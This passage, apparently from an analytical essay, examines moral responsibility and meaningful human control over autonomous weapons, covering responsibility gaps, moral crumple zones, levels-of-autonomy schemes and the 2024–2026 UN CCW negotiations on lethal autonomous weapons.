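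This reply works only if the officer knew about the risk or should have known. Suppose the weapon misidentifies one target in 20. An officer who has read that figure is to blame for ignoring it. If careless testers reported one in 10,000, most of the blame moves to them. The hard case is a machine that passed careful tests and then learned something new in the field. Even then, someone chose to let it keep learning after the tests, so there is a gap in responsibility only if that choice was also reasonable. Such cases are possible but much rarer than Sparrow's argument suggests.

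Several people can also share responsibility. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a system that steers an airliner away from a collision. The pilot should find out before the flight whether the system will allow the right response in an emergency. But the pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of this information, and if one of them did the job badly, that person may be to blame for a crash.

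A person might also accept responsibility in advance. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that people draw up a kind of contract before deploying a weapon, stating what it may do and who is accountable. This fits Sparrow's wording fairly well, which requires that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". But a promise to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy. An officer who signs for a weapon can take on a duty to explain what happened and help the victims, but whether the officer deserves punishment still depends on control and knowledge. A signature given under pressure would count for even less, and Devitt excludes people who were coerced.

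### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the demand that humans keep enough understanding of and influence over an attack to answer for it. Many governments liked the phrase, but it gave engineers little idea of what to build. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to fix this with two conditions, both of which a system has to meet:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
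- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold that person responsible.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these conditions from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for actions that come from their own way of deciding, provided it responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the human's way of deciding.

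Tracking requires that the system be able to react correctly if the facts are different, so one good result is not enough. Their example is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognised enemy trucks by the dust they raise would have a similar fault. It could hit the right trucks for weeks and then attack a school bus on a dirt road.

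Tracing a weapon's use to a responsible person requires more than knowing who ordered it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so they conclude that there is a responsibility gap. They also doubt that existing NATO targeting procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether it can operate lawfully in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off in time and whether the enemy could hack it, but a procedure that requires these judgements does not necessarily enable the commander to make them.

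Even with a human in the loop, a weapon can still fail both the tracking and tracing conditions. For example, a gun at "act" level 3 might detect warm, moving bodies and need a soldier's permission to fire. The soldier sees only a red light and has orders to press the button whenever it comes on. The soldier would press it for a passing farmer as well as for an enemy, so the system doesn't track the difference between them. If the engineers also leave responsibility to the army, and the army believes that the gun recognises soldiers, the system fails tracing as well.

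Suppose an officer sends a Harpy for 20 minutes over a small area of desert, where scouts have just confirmed that there is nothing but one known enemy radar and its crew. The officer understands the weapon and expects to answer for the attack, so the mission passes tracing. The Harpy can't detect civilians, but the officer would have cancelled the launch if the scouts had reported a family camping near the radar. The officer and the weapon together therefore track the relevant reasons until launch. They can't respond to a family that arrives ten minutes later, so the mission comes closer to passing tracking than the gun does but doesn't fully pass.

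In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) call this kind of arrangement "boxed autonomy", because people fix the targets, the time and the area beforehand. They think it suits known targets in predictable places, but not a Harpy NG that patrols for hours while people move in and out of the area. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept highly autonomous weapons if people confine them to suitable operations, but they doubted that the robots of 2018 could meet the tracking condition when starting attacks unsupervised on an unstructured battlefield.

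An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon to kill civilians may have meaningful control over it, and that control is why the commander is so clearly to blame. The conditions are also hard to measure. Examining the weapon isn't enough, because people first have to agree which reasons are relevant and how reliably the weapon must respond to them.

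### The moral crumple zone

A responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame, but people may also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She compares the operator to the crumple zone that protects a car's driver by absorbing the force of a crash, except that the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology.

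One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They reacted wrongly and stalled the aircraft, which hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots. Yet two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots mainly monitor the automation, and Airbus had already begun replacing this type of sensor because of icing.

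Elish points out that regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover fails, the human is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. A veto window can have the same effect. If the ship's gun provides the 5 seconds its specification requires, it has worked as designed. An inquiry that stopped there would conclude that the operator had failed to intervene.

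The label "on the loop" makes this conclusion tempting because it implies that a human can intervene, even if no one has checked whether that is possible in practice. "In the loop" carries a similar risk. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* reports that Elish objects to the belief that keeping a human in the loop means human judgement can always overrule the automation. When a weapon is out of the loop, there may be no operator close enough to blame, so people are more likely to examine the role of the commander or the manufacturer. Moving a weapon from out of the loop to on the loop could therefore make a junior sailor the obvious culprit without giving the sailor any useful control.

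Not every accident follows this pattern. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known cases. Its software could display an error suggesting that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians delivered another. Elish notes that the press blamed the computer, partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the same machine to illustrate "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a failure that it is hard to tell who is responsible.

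Elish studied public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, mostly in the United States. A few well-known accidents can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. Some operators do deserve blame. An operator who has 65 seconds and a clear picture of a friendly helicopter, but doesn't look at the screen, can't reasonably blame the design.

### Meaningful human command

Devitt's proposal addresses the problem that nobody can supervise every attack as it happens. Some systems act too fast for people, some act so slowly that people stop paying attention, and some operate in numbers too large for one person to follow. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients decide what treatment they want if they later become unable to choose. A commander would similarly prepare an "advance control directive" for a weapon. Simulations would slow down a fast weapon's possible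 actions, or speed up a slow one's, so that people could think them through before authorising any.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same name for a somewhat different idea. They start from mission command, a practice in which commanders set the purpose and limits of a mission but let subordinates choose how to carry it out. They want commanders to treat autonomous machines similarly. In their view, direct control wastes the machines' speed and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam.

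In a fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to report any detour that would lengthen the journey by more than 5 percent. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle tries to report this, but its message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour once contact returns, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

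The example makes the idea attractive but also shows a weakness in it. The vehicle went beyond its limit when nobody could stop it, and approval afterwards was enough because it had only taken a longer road. If an armed vehicle had orders to attack only north of a river, but lost contact, crossed the river and attacked there, later approval or disapproval wouldn't help anyone it had killed. A limit on the use of force would have to hold when the radio fails, which is when mission command relies most on initiative.

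Mission command also assumes that subordinates can bear responsibility, which machines can't. A lieutenant who exceeds an order can be to blame for it, so delegation moves some of the responsibility to the lieutenant. When a commander delegates to a machine, either humans keep that share or nobody bears it. Hepworth and colleagues concede that the mutual trust between commanders and subordinates doesn't extend to machines, though commanders can have confidence in them. They also accept that they may not always be able to predict what a machine will do, and they rely on constraints to shape its decisions instead. Devitt likewise leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns. If they aren't, a commander could sign a careful directive and still not know enough to deserve blame for what follows.

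Hepworth and colleagues reply that the use of a weapon always results from a chain of human decisions, so there is always a chain of responsibility. There is always someone to question, but in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the programmers and overconfident commanders also form such a chain, and none of them both understands the weapon and expects to be held responsible for it.

The medical comparison is also limited, because patients decide about their own bodies, whereas a commander's directive endangers other people without their consent. Advance planning is still valuable, and it is the only control over a weapon that nobody can recall. It works best alongside a veto, or in place of one where a veto is impossible and the mission is small and predictable.

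### Who decides to kill

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers and someone always answered for their attacks. They believe that letting a machine decide that a person should die violates human dignity. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from a campaign group that Sharkey helped to found, describes the idea of machines making this decision as abhorrent to almost everyone who considered it. Its writer wanted to declare human control a new principle because it did not necessarily follow from existing philosophy or law.

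Widespread disgust does not prove that something is wrong, so the objection needs a better foundation. In a later article, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow looks for one in just war theory. He concedes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but considers it strong enough to support a ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the principle of dignity requires people not to leave decisions about human lives, including those of enemy soldiers, to machines that are not moral agents.

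This objection depends on the difference between attacks that a human decides on and attacks that a machine decides on. In SIPRI's categories, the dividing line is between "in the loop" and "on the loop", provided that one applies them to the choice of target and not to the whole mission. On NASA's scale, it is between "act" levels 3 and 4. The Navy scale has no such line, because its level 4 includes weapons of both kinds. Someone who accepts the dignity objection could use SIPRI's categories or NASA's scale to say which weapons to reject, but would learn little from a weapon's level on the Navy scale.

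Vetoes make responsibility less clear. An operator who recognises an enemy soldier on the screen and deliberately lets the time for a veto run out has arguably decided to kill, while one who was looking away has not, even though the weapon is at the same level and fires at the same moment. Requiring approval avoids this problem because the weapon cannot fire without it. But an officer who spends 30 seconds on each name in a list of hundreds has technically made every decision, and it is hard to see how that shows the people on the list much more respect.

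The dignity objection also applies to some old weapons. An artillery officer often doesn't know who will die, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Defenders of the objection can reply that the artillery officer at least chooses a place and a moment, and many of them would readily condemn landmines. Sparrow did so in 2007, arguing that nobody who uses anti-personnel mines takes responsibility for who gets killed. The objection doesn't apply to a gun that shoots down missiles, which makes no decision about anyone's life unless it mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

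### The schemes and the two conditions

The dignity objection concerns only who decides, while blame depends on both control and knowledge. The schemes cover these two conditions very unevenly:

| Scheme | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | Whether a human has to act or can still intervene | Nothing explicit |
| NASA | Whether a human approves, vetoes or overrides an action | What data, analysis, options and reasons the computer shows |
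| Navy | Who can start an activity and, at level 4, whether a supervisor can redirect the machine | At levels 4 and 5, whether people can understand the machine |

SIPRI's categories could be read as requiring the operator to have some knowledge of the situation, although the definition doesn't require this reading. An operator who sees only a red light is hardly "in a position to intervene" in any useful sense. If everyone read the phrase that way, the imaginary ship would no longer count as on the loop, and its operator would be less likely to become a crumple zone.

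NASA's scale is the best of the three for judging an operator, because it covers both conditions. It is less helpful for judging the officer who launched a Harpy, because that officer's knowledge came from scouts and training rather than from a screen during the attack.

The Navy scale comes closest to the understanding that tracing requires, except at level 6. An officer who sends out a level 6 weapon may have no chance to correct it afterward, so the officer needs to understand it at least as well as someone who can still call it back.

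None of the schemes records whether anyone knew they would have to answer for the attack. Scales of automation often omit this, and Tsamados and colleagues endorse a similar criticism, that Sheridan and Verplank's levels ignore moral responsibility. Two identical guns could be at the same level even if one crew's captain had studied the gun's error rate and signed for its use, while everyone in the other crew assumed that somebody else had done so.

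## From levels of autonomy to specific limits on use

In 2012, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy, partly because a system can be at several levels at once. People delegate some of its functions and keep control of others. Suppose an uncrewed boat steers itself, decides together with its operator where to search, and fires only when a sailor gives the order. On the Navy scale, the boat is at level 6 for steering, level 5 for searching and level 1 for firing. The mix of levels also changes during a mission, for example when the boat stops searching and heads home.

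The board also thought that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how well it works with its operator. Suppose a targeting program misidentifies 10 of every 100 objects and its operator catches half of the mistakes, so 5 get through. Halving the program's error rate would reduce that to an average of 2.5, while a clearer display that let the operator catch 9 of the 10 mistakes would reduce it to 1. Neither improvement changes the weapon's "act" level, so an engineer trying to raise that level would have no reason to make either.

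The board wanted designers to ask who needs to control what, from the operator of a single vehicle up to the mission commander, and how the division of work between people and machines should change during the mission. It also wanted them to weigh trade-offs openly. For example, a system tuned for the conditions its engineers expect may cope badly with surprises.

SIPRI's functional approach and NASA's four columns address part of this criticism because they rate functions separately, which the Navy scale doesn't do. None of the three measures how well a particular crew works with a particular machine.

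### In defence of simple scales

Andrew Williams knew of these problems when he wrote his chapter for the book he edited with Scharre, but he still thought simple scales were useful to policymakers and easy to write into rules. A rule such as "No attacks above act level 3" fits on one line, a minister can understand it without knowing how a radar works, and a parliament can check whether the armed forces follow it. The Pentagon itself put categories into Directive 3000.09 in the same year that the board rejected levels.

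The board was mainly advising people who design and buy unmanned systems, while Williams was writing for policymakers, so both could be right. But a short rule is useful only if it separates good cases from bad ones, and this one often wouldn't. It would allow the gun fired by a soldier who presses a button whenever a red light comes on, but forbid the 20-minute Harpy mission against a lone radar in the desert, even though the officer in charge of that mission understands far more about what will happen than the soldier does.

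Governments would also have to agree on which weapons the rule covers. Taddeo and Blanchard found that official definitions of autonomous weapons stress different features: the weapon's autonomy, its ability to adapt, the human's control over it, and the purpose of using it. A ship's Phalanx gun meets the ICRC's definition because it can select and attack targets by itself. It doesn't meet the British definition because it can't understand "higher-level intent", or the Dutch one because its crew can switch it off. Governments could therefore agree on the facts about the gun and still disagree about whether a treaty on autonomous weapons should cover it.

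Taddeo and Blanchard argue that such differences lead governments to work on different problems and make agreement harder. Under their own definition, a weapon can be autonomous whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. Human control is then a matter for regulation, and a government can't avoid the subject by saying that its weapon has an abort button.

### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

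In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) based their approach on human control instead. They did so partly to avoid the dispute over definitions, and partly because requirements for people go out of date more slowly than descriptions of technology. The report came from a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC, which had brought experts together in Stockholm for two days in June 2019.

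They see the core problem in how an autonomous weapon is triggered. Its surroundings set it off, so the person who activates it doesn't know or choose exactly what it will attack, when or where, and the consequences are hard to predict. That person has to reduce the uncertainty in other ways, and Boulanin and colleagues sort these into three types:

- *Limits on the weapon's use.* People restrict the type of target and task, the area, the time and the size of the effects. They also make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon or that it fails safely. An officer might program a Harpy to attack one kind of radar within a small area for 20 minutes.
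- *Limits on the environment.* People use the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, or keep them out while it operates. An army might fence off the land in front of a sentry gun.
- *Limits through human–machine interaction.* Someone supervises the weapon and steps in where necessary. A sailor might switch off Phalanx when a friendly helicopter approaches.

SIPRI's loop categories describe only the last of these. A weapon can therefore operate under tight limits with a human out of the loop, or under hardly any limits with a human on the loop, apart from supervision by an operator who may be tired.

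Under the legal test that Boulanin and colleagues propose, the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in an attack and be able to limit them as IHL requires. An invented example shows how the limits can together meet this test. Suppose a weapon searches for military trucks but would also attack one model of civilian lorry, and one such lorry appears per hour in every 100 square kilometres. The table assumes that the lorries appear independently of each other and that each limit is added to those above it.

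| Limits in force | Expected number of lorries attacked | Chance of attacking at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km² for 6 hours | 6 | 99.8% |
| 25 km² for 1 hour | 0.25 | 22% |
| Roadblocks keep out four in five lorries | 0.05 | 5% |
| An operator stops four in five of the remaining attacks | 0.01 | 1% |

The smaller area and shorter time cut the risk by a factor of 24, while the roadblocks and the operator each cut it by a factor of 5. A veto is much safer as an addition to other limits than as the only protection. If the operator were as trusting as the Patriot crews of 2003, the chance of hitting a lorry would rise from 1 percent to 5 percent, but without the other limits it would be 99.8 percent.

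Under these limits, a weapon that searches a smaller area for less time will find fewer enemy trucks, so commanders will want to loosen them. Some limits are also impossible to apply in some places. Soldiers can put up roadblocks around a training ground or a base, but seldom in a town that the enemy holds. The calculation works only if someone knows roughly how many lorries to expect. An officer who doesn't know can't be reasonably certain of the outcome, and would have to choose a different weapon or place.

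The report takes no position on whether governments should adopt binding rules, standards or just best practices. It recommends that whatever they adopt set out duties for people and not rely on technical fixes. It also suggests that ethical concerns may call for stricter limits on weapons that attack people.

### How much supervision each weapon needs

Someone still has to decide how closely a human should supervise a particular weapon. Sharkey tried to answer this with five levels, which range from a human who deliberates about a target to a program that attacks without human involvement. They avoid much of the Defense Science Board's criticism because they rank what the person does rather than how clever the machine is. At his ideal level, the person understands the situation around the target, thinks actively about the attack, has enough time to do so, can notice if something has changed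 since the planning, and can quickly call the attack off.

If governments required level 1 or 2 for every weapon, ships would lose their last defence against missiles, because nobody has time to deliberate about a missile that will hit in a few seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore propose that the level should depend on the weapon and how people use it. The strictest levels would be the default, and a weapon could operate with less supervision only if governments had agreed on an exception for that kind of weapon and use. The relevant factors include whether the weapon is defending or attacking, whether it aims at people or objects, whether it loiters, and how predictable its surroundings are.

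They test possible exceptions against three jobs that they think a human should do: prevent a malfunction from causing a massacre, be accountable for the attack, and make sure that a moral agent takes the decisions about people's lives. There is a good case for exempting a ship's gun that shoots only at missiles, because the third job hardly arises and a human who can stop the gun still does the first two to some extent. There is almost no case for exempting a sentry gun beside a public road, because every decision to fire it is a decision about people's lives.

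The rule resembles the exemptions in Directive 3000.09, which could probably cover a system like Patriot even though it fires at crewed aircraft. Any international list of exceptions could have similar loopholes, and each government would have an interest in wording the list to include weapons it already owned.

### What the UN negotiators wrote

The UN talks have mostly followed the approach of specific limits. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they instructed a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This meant writing the contents of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would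 be a treaty. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft over 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026.

The version of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains no levels of autonomy. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures by which states should ensure it:

- Commanders operate the weapon within a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
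- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example because they have limited its types of target, its operating time and area, and the number of attacks it can carry out by itself.
- The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without a human, even through machine learning.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
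- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Most of these measures would belong to the first of SIPRI and the ICRC's three types of control, limits on the weapon's use. Supervision during the attack is optional. Because the deactivation requirement contains the words "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall could meet it by destroying itself at the end of its mission. A Harpy on a short mission against a known radar might satisfy the whole list, although it is out of the loop.

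The draft sets no numerical limits, so a perimeter of 500 by 500 kilometres is as "defined" as one of 5 by 5. The protection therefore depends on how strictly governments interpret phrases like "adequately anticipated". A rule that required approval for every attack would leave less room for interpretation, but it would also forbid the desert mission.

### What changed before September 2026

The ICRC supported the next draft, from July 2026, as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it thought they would create a significant risk of illegal attacks in almost any realistic battle, such as shooting soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

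It also wanted governments to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other things become lawful targets only temporarily. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target until they get out, but a weapon programmed an hour earlier cannot detect that they have left. Earlier drafts included this restriction, according to the ICRC, but the negotiators removed it.

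These two additions would outlaw the sentry gun in its unsupervised mode but not the Harpy, although all three schemes rate the two weapons about the same. Even with the limit, someone would still have to check the surroundings of the Harpy's target, because a military radar is military by nature even when it stands next to a hospital.

The chair made further changes in the last week. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explains that he deleted a paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria regretted the deletion because the paragraph dealt with manufacturing. The chair also changed a passage on understanding the weapon to require only that people *can* understand it, since it is hard to ensure that they do. This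 weakens the requirement, because a weapon with an excellent manual would meet it even if the officer who launched the weapon had never read the manual.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that weakened it. The negotiators cut the references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained that a few delegations had demanded deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. The ICRC had called the requirements for predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. Without them, the text has no explicit answer to the problem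 Boulanin and colleagues started from, that the user doesn't know what the weapon will do.

### Which weapons the adopted text covers

The report does give governments a common description of lethal autonomous weapons, which they had failed to agree on for more than ten years. The description covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It has no levels either, and only separates systems that have this capability from those that don't.

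The United Nations transcript of the last day's meeting records the chair explaining that, as the group understood the description, only a system's capability counts, not its purpose or main function. This greatly affects weapons with several modes. The Super aEgis II would be covered even while an operator fires it, because it can fire by itself. Phalanx would probably be covered too, because it can shoot down crewed aircraft, although the navy bought it to shoot down missiles.

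The chair also explained what counts as a human choosing the target. If the people planning an attack select a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a specific group of targets. If they give the weapon a category, such as tanks, and it identifies which objects to attack, the system is covered. The Pentagon makes nearly the same distinction in the 2023 version of its directive. Neither text addresses cases where the formation scatters before the weapon arrives.

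In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari finds another gap. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the final text covers components that merely operate together with it. In a modern network, one sensor may find the target, a program elsewhere may check it, and the closest launcher may fire. The combination can differ for every attack, so nobody can list its parts in advance. Sari suggests governments might even have to legally review sensors that are not weapons. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

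However, the broad wording has the advantage that it doesn't exclude software that selects targets just because the software runs on a computer outside the drone. If an army connected a program like Lavender to armed drones and let them attack the people the program selected without anyone's approval, the wording would cover the whole arrangement.

### What "control and human judgment" requires

Under the adopted report, using these weapons lawfully requires control and human judgment. States already disagree about how much. Italy welcomed the idea that people can exercise this control and judgment "directly or indirectly", and thought the report included measures to put them into practice. Panama complained that the report lacked practical guidance on this point.

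Turkey stated before the adoption that the words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. This reading is plausible and by itself harmless, since even the strictest limits that Boulanin and colleagues discuss don't require someone to steer the weapon constantly. But if the words add nothing to existing law, they can't settle cases where that law is unclear, such as how long a Harpy may circle before the officer's last decision is too old to count.

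### The conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to a review conference of all the parties in November. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting a week after the adoption, shows how far apart governments were on what should come next:

| State | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Sees no convincing case for new bans or restrictions; each state should choose its own methods of human control |
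| United States | Wants several more years of expert work on how existing law applies and which measures help states to comply |
| China | Supports developing rules further, under a mandate that everyone can accept |
| India | Wants more deliberation, without stigmatising the technology or hindering legitimate research |
| United Kingdom | Wants a new mandate that builds on the report and keeps broad support |
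| France | Could accept treaty negotiations, but would also work on another mandate |
| Austria and South Africa | Want negotiations to start, because more discussion would not be enough |

Switzerland wanted a binding agreement but was open to combining it with political commitments. Turkey opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding agreement.

Support for binding rules had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots published a higher figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though supporting a binding agreement isn't quite the same as supporting negotiations on this text. Under the consensus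 rule, however, even a large majority can't overrule one party's objection.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the conference achieved little. The parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

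The content of future rules may matter as much as their legal form. A binding treaty that required "control and human judgment" but set no limits on targets, area or time would let each government decide what control means, which is close to what Russia asked for in September. A nonbinding agreement with precise limits might change more in practice, at least among armed forces that chose to follow it.
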